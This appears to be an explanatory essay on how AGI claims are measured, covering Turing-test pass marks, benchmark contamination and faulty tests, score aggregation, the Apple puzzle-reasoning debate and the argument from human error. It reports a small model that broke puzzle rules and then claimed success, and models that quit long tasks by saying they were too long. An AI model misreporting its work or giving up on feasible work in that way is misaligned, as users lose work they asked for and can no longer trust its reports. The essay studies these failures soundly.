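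Even that failure depends on the pass mark. In 1950, Turing predicted that machines would eventually fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 would have met that figure without the role. But Turing's figure was a forecast, and a test of whether judges can tell a machine from a person needs a pass mark close to 50%.

The usual objection is that judges can be fooled. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly uses simple rules to turn the user's statements into questions. Judges took it for the human 23% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure its intelligence. Their mistakes show that some judges need little evidence to believe they are talking to a person, and a model can exploit this by making small talk and typing casually.

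The result still has some value despite the objection, because GPT-4.5 had to follow a conversation and respond plausibly to whatever the judge wrote, which ELIZA cannot do for long. But five minutes of chat tests only a small part of what the main definitions of AGI require. For example, a judge who asked only for jokes would not learn whether the model could do a week's accounting.

User votes have a similar weakness. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology news site, cautions that the ranking reflects preference and not absolute ability. In the last week of November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, was seventh in Arena's overall ranking, and Astra was not in the top ten.

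### Faulty answer keys and prior exposure

A score can also mislead because the test marks correct answers as wrong, or because the model has seen the questions before.

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to repair existing code, and automated tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. That September, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

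OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, the tests rejected some correct solutions. For example, a programmer might fix the bug but fail because the test checked for a detail that the problem description didn't mention. These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a programmer who fixed every bug could lose many points.

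The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This can raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. A score of 80% might therefore be too high or too low as a measure of a model's programming ability, and nobody can correct it without knowing the size of both effects.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model can still learn from similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC. Their puzzles are grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This was the correct code, but the test instructions had not mentioned the code or ARC. The model had evidently learned the format in training.

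A developer can go much further than this without obtaining the secret questions. It can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and then train on the successful reasoning. Little in the secret puzzles will then be new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the earlier versions were vulnerable to this because their public and private puzzles were similar, which is why the private games in the new version differ more from the public ones.

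It is unclear whether that precaution has been enough. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the games became public, scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar games may have helped. It cites Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved much less. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than an older Claude model.

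Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games but acknowledges that Witness cannot identify the data Anthropic used. Astra may also have trained on such games, since it too came out after the format was public. Such training matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, because practice on similar games counts as experience and lowers the credit for each win. Under OpenAI's Charter, it would not matter how a system learned its job.

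### Combining scores on different abilities

ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what people mean by intelligence. A test of breadth has to cover several abilities and combine the results with an aggregation rule, a formula that turns them into a single score or a pass/fail result. Some people deny that intelligence fits on a single scale, but anyone who reports a total has to choose a rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities up to 10 points and add them up. Their paper scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

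| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra, so its score of zero for storing memories does not show that Astra has the same weakness.

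Adding points with equal weights gives the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%.

An ordinary average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. GPT-5 scores above the halfway mark even though it cannot store lasting memories. The same happens within each ability. GPT-5 received no credit for avoiding invented answers but still earned 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval because it could produce ideas and words fluently.

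Other rules penalize weak abilities more heavily. The minimum is the score on the weakest ability. The geometric mean multiplies all ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores zero on at least one ability, so its overall score is 0% under either rule.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area and that an average hides serious gaps. He does not want to use only the strictest rules, however, because they give almost no credit for progress elsewhere. His solution is to calculate many kinds of average and then average those. With each ability scored from 0 to 1, the general formula is:

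$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

- The scores on the ten abilities are s₁ to s₁₀.
- The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Lower values are stricter.
- At p = 1, the result is the ordinary average.
- As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean.
- At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull almost to zero.

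Fourati's "coherence" score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. A system with equal scores on every ability gets the same result at every p, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. GPT-5 gets about 24%. Fourati calculated this from an earlier version of the ten scores, which added up to 58%.

His table lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The true value is zero, because one of the ten scores is zero, but he replaces that score with a tiny positive number. The result depends on which number he chooses. With the ten scores in the table above, one-thousandth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 31%, one-millionth gives 15%, and one-billionth gives 8%. No measurement of GPT-5 can determine which number is right, because all three stand for a model that stored nothing.

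Under the strict rules, a small improvement in the weakest area can also look like a huge advance. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that scores 30% on storing memories and otherwise matches GPT-5. Here is the effect of that change on the published scores:

| Aggregation rule | GPT-5 | With 3 points for storing memories |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
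| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

The new memory barely changes the average, but it raises the geometric mean from zero to about halfway up the scale, so someone who followed the geometric mean might conclude that a single release had taken AI from nothing to halfway to general intelligence.

As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC puzzles. Two configurations of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% there. But percentages on two different tests have no common unit, so the close match may be a coincidence. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. If the two scales corresponded, Opus 5 would have almost no serious gaps left, which would need separate evidence.

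The choice of formula makes no difference to Hendrycks and colleagues' own criterion, because they require 100%, and a system with full marks on every ability gets 100% under all these formulas. The choice matters to people who say how close a system is to AGI, or who would accept a lower pass mark. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5 would already have been an AGI by the ordinary average, but less than halfway to that mark by Fourati's measure.

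### Does a structure found in people apply to machines?

The ten abilities come from research on people. Psychologists gave many people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who remembered lists of words well also remembered pictures well, for example, the psychologists took this as a sign that both tests relied on the same memory ability. They also found that people who are strong in one of these broad abilities tend to be strong in the others.

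This pattern lets us use a person's test score to infer abilities the test did not measure. An adult who is excellent at calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so nobody needs to test for that. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories. For a model like this, a high score in one area is a much weaker reason to expect competence in another.

Fourati argues for strict aggregation because human abilities depend on one another. He says that because people need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, a severe weakness in one area should limit the whole system. GPT-5's results do not fit this well. It scored 4 out of 10 for working memory, yet got perfect marks in mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems.

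Outside software can also compensate for a machine's weakness by storing its notes and returning them when needed, much as the Provider Adapter preserved Astra's reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities because a system might otherwise use such a workaround to succeed. An employer might not care if the workaround is reliable. They disagree about what should count as part of the system, and correlations among people cannot settle that question.

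To find out whether machines have a similar structure, researchers could give the same tests to many models and see which scores rise and fall together. Two models are far too few, and even a clear pattern among hundreds would need careful interpretation, because companies often train on similar data and try to improve the same popular benchmarks. For example, scores in mathematics and programming might rise together only because developers were working on both.

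The ten abilities can still serve as a reasonable checklist, since a well-educated adult has all of them and a machine that lacks one differs from such an adult in a way that may matter. But using them this way requires deciding which human abilities an AGI must have. The research on people shows how their abilities vary together, which is not enough to justify equal weights for machines or to show that a machine missing one ability cannot be general.

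### Choosing the pass mark

Before Astra existed, the ARC-AGI-3 paper defined beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency, on average, in private games that the system sees for the first time. Astra did this with the Provider Adapter on the private games ARC Prize used. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

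The last three words of that quotation are important because ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It gave its reasons again when it published Astra's results. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Outside a game, people often have to decide what is worth doing and may never learn whether they chose well.

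This makes the test more useful for rejecting a claim of AGI than for establishing one. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a human can, a system that cannot learn games ordinary people can learn is not an AGI, but learning all of them would show only that the system can acquire that kind of skill. ARC Prize used the argument for rejection in April 2026, when it published its data on human players and wrote that "we do not yet have AGI".

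ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. By that standard, Astra has not yet met a condition that the foundation considers necessary for AGI. Someone who regards preserved reasoning as a normal part of the system would say that Astra has met the condition, but would still need evidence from other kinds of tasks before calling it AGI.

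## What do a system's mistakes show about its intelligence?

Critics often answer claims of AGI by pointing to a system's mistakes. The same mistake can support at least five different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes | One confirmed mistake |
| It makes mistakes more often than people do | Results for the system and a stated reference group on the same tasks, under comparable conditions |
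| It makes mistakes that people do not make | Results for both on each question, not only their total scores |
| It fails when a problem it can solve changes slightly | Results on the original and the altered problem, ideally from people as well |
| It does not notice or signal that it may be wrong | Its stated confidence, or a chance to decline, alongside its results |

A screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word shows only that the chatbot makes mistakes. Someone who shares it is usually making a further claim, perhaps that no person would have got it wrong or that the chatbot should have expressed some doubt.

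Two test-takers can have equal total scores and find different things hard, so total scores are not enough to compare them. Suppose a person and a machine each miss 20 questions out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss only about four of the same questions. If they miss 15 of the same questions, they probably find similar things hard.

### Apple's puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, started a public argument in June 2025 about what such mistakes mean. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger, and so harder, without changing the rules.

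In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move all the smaller ones out of the way and later has to move them back on top. If L(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

$$L(n) = 2L(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

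Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The remaining puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The researchers concentrated on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. A solution could be longer than necessary, but it failed if it contained even one illegal move.

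Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none of the nine-disk ones. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings, and made their first mistake as early as the fourth move.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain level of complexity.

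A sudden collapse is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small, constant error rate would also produce one. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

A constant error rate does not explain all the failures. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. A model that errs about once in 50 moves would finish a 31-move puzzle only about half the time, yet Claude almost always finished it. Its moves must therefore have become less reliable on larger puzzles. Occasional slips cannot explain the failures in River Crossing either, since a model that is right 99% of the time would complete 11 crossings about nine times out of ten.

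### Impossible puzzles and output limits

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across, but Apple's researchers had tested puzzles with six or more and counted every answer as a failure.

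The revised Apple paper leaves out those puzzles. This correction does not affect the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen also argued that the models lacked room to write out long answers. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could produce up to 64,000 per answer. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a full solution for 12 disks would fit within that limit, and one for eight disks would take only about 2,550 tokens. He acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and suggested that they were stopping early to keep their answers short.

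This explanation is hard to reconcile with the first illegal moves, which came long before the models ran out of room. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no truncated answers.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. Over ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. The copies often followed the rules but moved the same disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

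The same model did much better at River Crossing. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across, without any actor leaving their own agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where far fewer sequences work. It had little trouble with the two-seat boat that the Apple researchers had used for three pairs. The failures with three pairs therefore showed a weakness of particular models rather than of all reasoning models.

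Lawsen also asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with "very high accuracy", although he ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably appear in the models' training data. They compared Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in an integration exam. They had also given models a solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and found that accuracy did not improve. Together, these results suggest that the models could state the method but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. Likewise, a human programmer might well write the program in a few minutes and then make a mistake while listing 255 moves by hand.

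Shojaee and colleagues also saw no improvement when they supplied a method for the checkers puzzle, and took this as further evidence that models cannot follow instructions step by step. That experiment is less convincing because the method was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it perfectly would still have had to find the solution by trial and error.

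### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may still get 48,397 × 7,216 wrong without paper. The wrong answer reflects limited working memory and would be a poor reason to say they cannot multiply. Too little time, unclear instructions or an awkward format can also hide an ability.

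Anyone can blame a failure on some limit after the fact, so this explanation should come with a prediction that removing the limit will improve performance. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for long answers and Gemini still failed, so output length was not its main problem.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied a different limit. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, then separated wrong solutions from answers that stopped early with a statement that the task was too long. They call this early stopping "context anxiety" and used several other language models to check the reasoning for it.

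| Model | Share of failures due to stopping early |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The Apple study relied mainly on the two models with the highest shares, which partly supports Lawsen's suggestion about early stopping. However, the Apple researchers analysed only answers in the format they had requested. This may have excluded many incomplete answers, and it helps explain why their account focuses on illegal moves.

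A model that stops early might have failed even if it had continued. To test whether the habit of stopping mattered, Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. Early stopping fell by more than half, and accuracy rose more than it did after training on all correct solutions, including those with complaints. Since both kinds of training used correct solutions, the habit of stopping early had probably prevented some successes.

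By contrast, nearly nine out of ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were wrong solutions. These percentages break down each model's failures by type, so they don't measure how often each model failed.

Engineers can also work around a model's unreliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system splits the task into single moves and chooses each one by a vote among repeated model calls. Its success shows that models can choose individual moves well enough for voting to remove the errors. It doesn't show that a single model can keep track of a long task, because the engineers designed the system so that no model has to.

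*LEAD* (2026) diagnoses errors more precisely by giving the model the best strategy and requiring it to write down each move and the resulting position. A tester can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the position incorrectly.

### Did people take the same test?

Neither the Apple study nor Lawsen's reply reports how well people do on the puzzles. The collapse at eight disks therefore cannot show that models are less reliable than people, even if the puzzle looks easy.

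A useful human baseline would test people under conditions comparable to those of the models, which could write thousands of words of working but could not handle real disks. People should probably have pen and paper but no physical puzzle, and should have to write down all 255 moves. One slip would count as failure. Some people would surely give up, and the researchers would need to decide in advance whether to count them.

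In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against what he calls "anthropofabulation", the mistake of judging machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. In the puzzle debate, a critic would make this mistake by assuming that anyone who understands the Tower of Hanoi can list hundreds of moves perfectly.

Even with real human data, unequal test conditions can create a false gap between people and machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to check whether a difference in behaviour comes from a difference in ability or from something more superficial. For example, an image classifier usually has to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person asked what a picture shows can say anything. If the classifier calls an odd shape a "crossword puzzle", that may have been the closest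 label available. Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which place similar constraints on people and machines.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed how much test conditions can matter in a study of nested grammar. In the sentence "The keys that the teachers near the door want are missing", a reader has to match "want" with "teachers" and "are" with "keys", although other nouns come between them. Earlier research had suggested that language models handle such sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not.

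Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, much less material than the people had received. The models then did better than the people, and they also handled more deeply nested sentences than the human experiment had included. When he reexamined the human data, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The original comparison had therefore partly measured the effect of training.

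Some failures by a machine still matter despite this result. For example, an employer might reasonably care that one worker needs instructions and another does not. But a test that gives instructions only to the people cannot show that people have an ability the machine lacks.

### Changing the problem

A system that has learned a method should still be able to use it when an irrelevant detail changes. In an earlier project, GSM-Symbolic, several of the Apple researchers tested this with school arithmetic. They changed the names and numbers in existing problems, and to some they added a remark that had no effect on the answer.

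In one of these problems, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis from the last day are smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has. Some models subtracted the five small ones. Adding remarks like the one about size reduced accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested.

A child might fall for the same trick, so the claim about changed problems is stronger when people have been tested on them too. Shojaee and colleagues describe a rough comparison using the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students that has new problems every year. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models scored lower in 2025.

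The researchers suggest that the models' training data included some of the older problems. This fits the results, but the evidence has gaps because different students take the exam each year and the 2025 problems were new, not slightly altered versions of the old ones.

Familiarity may also explain part of the puzzle results. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed in River Crossing after a few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the number of moves a puzzle requires is a poor measure of its difficulty for a model.

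### The same ratings for different reasons

A system can also agree with people without judging as they do. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate news outlets. They compared the results with reliability ratings from two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and with the judgments of non-experts. The models and the non-experts followed the same structured procedure, which makes the comparison between them fairer than many others.

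The models often matched the experts' ratings, but Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on word associations and statistical patterns instead of applying standards of good journalism to each case. For instance, a model might have learned that certain phrases are common on unreliable sites.

Such a model could do very well until someone published false stories in sober language. A critic could test whether the difference in method matters by rewriting unreliable articles in that style and checking whether the model's ratings change while experts' ratings stay the same. If the model's ratings remained as accurate as before, the different method would be a weak reason to call it less intelligent.

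### Which claims hold for current systems?

The newest models in these studies still make mistakes on large puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Both generally reached higher levels than the older models, but no model solved the hardest puzzles about measuring water with two jugs. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level.

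Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt collapse in performance as a sign that models rely on patterns instead of real step-by-step reasoning, which they would expect to decline gradually. But their own formula for the chance of success on a long puzzle multiplies the chances of success at each step, so it predicts a sharp drop even if the model reasons the same way throughout.

Some of the failures may also come from the required format. Nearly every model failed even the easiest Sudoku, which it had to read and answer as a string of 81 characters. GPT-5 Pro solved only the first Sudoku level, although it solved logic problems up to the sixth level. A model that can solve the logic problems might do better with a Sudoku laid out as a grid, but someone would have to test that.

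Whether current models make more mistakes than people depends on the task and on which people they are compared with, so the evidence cannot show that models make more mistakes in general. There is no human result for these puzzles, and Lampinen's study is a reason not to assume what it would be.

Some evidence, mostly models' uneven results, supports the claim that they make mistakes people would not make. GPT-5 Pro could solve difficult logic problems but failed at a level of the Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. In the Apple study, Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. However, people also have uneven abilities, and only comparing people and models on the same puzzles could show whether the patterns differ.

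Better evidence shows that models make mistakes when problems are changed. Irrelevant remarks misled models in GSM-Symbolic, and newer models still fail when a familiar puzzle is made larger. But a larger puzzle also requires more steps, so it is a less clear test than a changed name or an added remark. The strong results on altered arithmetic come from models that are now about two years old, so applying them to current models would require a new test.

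There is also evidence that models fail to detect their mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then placed disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that all the disks had reached the final peg, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

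GPT-5 Pro is far stronger but may have a related problem. In tests by Utsho and colleagues, it almost never produced an incomplete or unreadable answer, so most of its failures were complete but wrong solutions. The researchers call this failing "gracefully". A complete wrong answer can be worse for a user than one that breaks off, because nothing about it reveals the error.

The test gave the model little opportunity to express doubt, though, because it had to answer in a strict format and any departure counted as a failure. A better test would let both the model and people state how confident they were or decline to answer. None of these studies tested Astra, which came out after all of them, so whether it notices such mistakes is still unknown.

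## Can a test that humans would fail disqualify a machine?

When critics list an AI system's mistakes, its defenders often answer that people make mistakes too. This is the argument from human error. Let K stand for some kind of mistake, such as stating a falsehood with confidence. The argument then has five steps:

1. If mistakes of kind K rule out general intelligence, nobody who makes them has general intelligence.
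2. People make mistakes of kind K.
3. So if mistakes of kind K rule out general intelligence, people do not have it.
4. People do have general intelligence.
5. So mistakes of kind K do not rule out general intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 must also accept step 5. Step 1 is only an explanation of what "rule out" means, and few people deny step 4. People mostly dispute step 2, which can be true or false of the same incident depending on how one describes K.

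### Four descriptions of one mistake

Qwen3-4B, the small model that tried the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, put a large disk on a smaller one and later reported that it had solved the puzzle. Here are four ways to describe what went wrong:

| Description of the mistake | Do people make it? | Can it rule out general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The model got something wrong | Yes | No |
| It lost its place in a long series of moves | Almost certainly | No |
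| It broke a rule and then reported success | Some people probably would, but nobody has measured how many | Probably not |
| It did this more often than people working under the same conditions | Typical people do not, by definition | Possibly, but the critic needs data on both |

A defender will prefer the first description, and a critic will prefer the last. The critic can legitimately choose a narrower description, but needs to explain why that kind of mistake matters. Otherwise a critic could always win by choosing a mistake that only a computer can make, such as misreading a file format.

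Step 2 needs only one person who makes the mistake and is still generally intelligent. David Duffy, a commenter on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He does not think such a condition deprives anyone of general intelligence. If he is right, being unable to store memories does not deprive a machine of it either.

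That conclusion concerns general intelligence, and many definitions of AGI require more. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require a machine to match a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities, including memory. Even a highly intelligent person with severe amnesia would not meet that standard, and neither would a machine that stores nothing.

The argument also deals with one kind of mistake at a time. A good doctor may have a poor memory, be bad at arithmetic, or be too sure of a first impression, but someone with all three faults might not be a good doctor.

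### Turing on infallible machines

Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument on 20 February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists it as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* includes the lecture's best-known line: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 10*, Turing also asked for "fair play" for the machine and said the aim was a machine that learns from experience.

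The argument from human error shows at most that an intelligent machine may make mistakes. Turing made a stronger claim, that it must be free to make them. His 1950 paper suggests why. Anyone who draws general conclusions from limited experience will sometimes be wrong. In his example, English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. A machine that accepted only what it could prove would avoid such mistakes, but it would learn very little about the world.

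Turing (1950) answered the objection that machines cannot think because they never make mistakes. He argued that it confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine produces a false statement, which can happen even when every part is working.

A language model that invents a court case normally makes an error of conclusion, since nothing in the computer has broken. Turing's distinction explains how such an error is possible but doesn't make it excusable. He also imagined a machine that types "0 = 1" again and again, which nobody would call intelligent even though it could be in perfect working order.

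Turing came closest to the modern argument when he discussed an objection from mathematics. He had proved in the 1930s that for any computer there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. For example, suppose someone builds a machine D that contains a copy of machine C and does the opposite of whatever C predicts. We ask C whether D will ever answer "yes". If C answers that it will, D never does, and if C answers that it won't, D answers "yes" at once. C can therefore avoid being wrong only by never answering.

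Some critics took this as proof that human minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had shown that human minds are free of such limits. He wrote that we "too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's failure. He added that another machine might answer the question that the first could not.

A person is in a similar position when asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. The parallel is loose, because a person can explain what is wrong with the question, but we do not think people less intelligent because they cannot answer it correctly with "yes" or "no".

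### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used the argument to defend a much bolder claim, answering yes to the title question of their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The group consisted of a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in both philosophy and data science.

They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They do not require a machine to be perfect, master every task, work like a brain or surpass people.

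Chen and colleagues think that no single test can settle the matter, so they sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the leading models of the time had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third for general intelligence, because few people reach it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their observation that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for these models. For example, we assume that a stranger on a train is generally intelligent after a few minutes of conversation.

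Chen and colleagues give two answers to the objection that models hallucinate, meaning that they state invented things as facts. They say that hallucination is becoming less common, and that it would not disqualify a model anyway, because people have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions and often assert them confidently. The second answer, the argument from human error, works against the view that a single confident falsehood rules out general intelligence.

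Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that the word "hallucination" makes two different things sound alike. Marcus agrees in *Humans versus Machines*. He writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a language model has no intentions or financial interests and makes its errors through a different process. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) instead emphasises a similarity. It draws on a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this view, illusions and false memories are a side effect of prediction, and perhaps an unavoidable part of intelligence.

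A difference in cause answers the argument only if it also leads to different mistakes. Two witnesses might each confidently name the wrong colour for a car, one because he misremembered it and the other because he paid no attention to the colour and named the most common one for that model. A rule against confident falsehoods disqualifies both. But the guesser will go wrong mainly on unusual cars, even those he saw a minute ago, and a lawyer who knows this can predict which of his answers to distrust. If language models behave like the guesser, critics can describe K as failure on unusual cases, but they would then need to show that people fail on those cases less often.

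### Optical illusions and altered photographs

Image classifiers, which label what a picture shows, make a mistake that seems especially inhuman. They can give a photograph a completely different label after someone alters it too slightly for people to notice. Searching for such alterations is an adversarial test, a test whose items someone has chosen or changed to make the system fail. Critics have taken the results as proof that the programs never understood what they were labelling.

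In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that inference by comparing altered images with the optical illusions that fool people. In one common illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. A creature immune to the illusion might find our mistake ridiculous, but it would be wrong to conclude that we lack general intelligence.

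They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that altered images contain patterns that classifiers use consistently and people cannot see. The classifiers are therefore not responding at random, which makes their mistakes easier to understand. But a classifier that calls a strawberry a toy poodle has still failed if its job was to say what a person would see.

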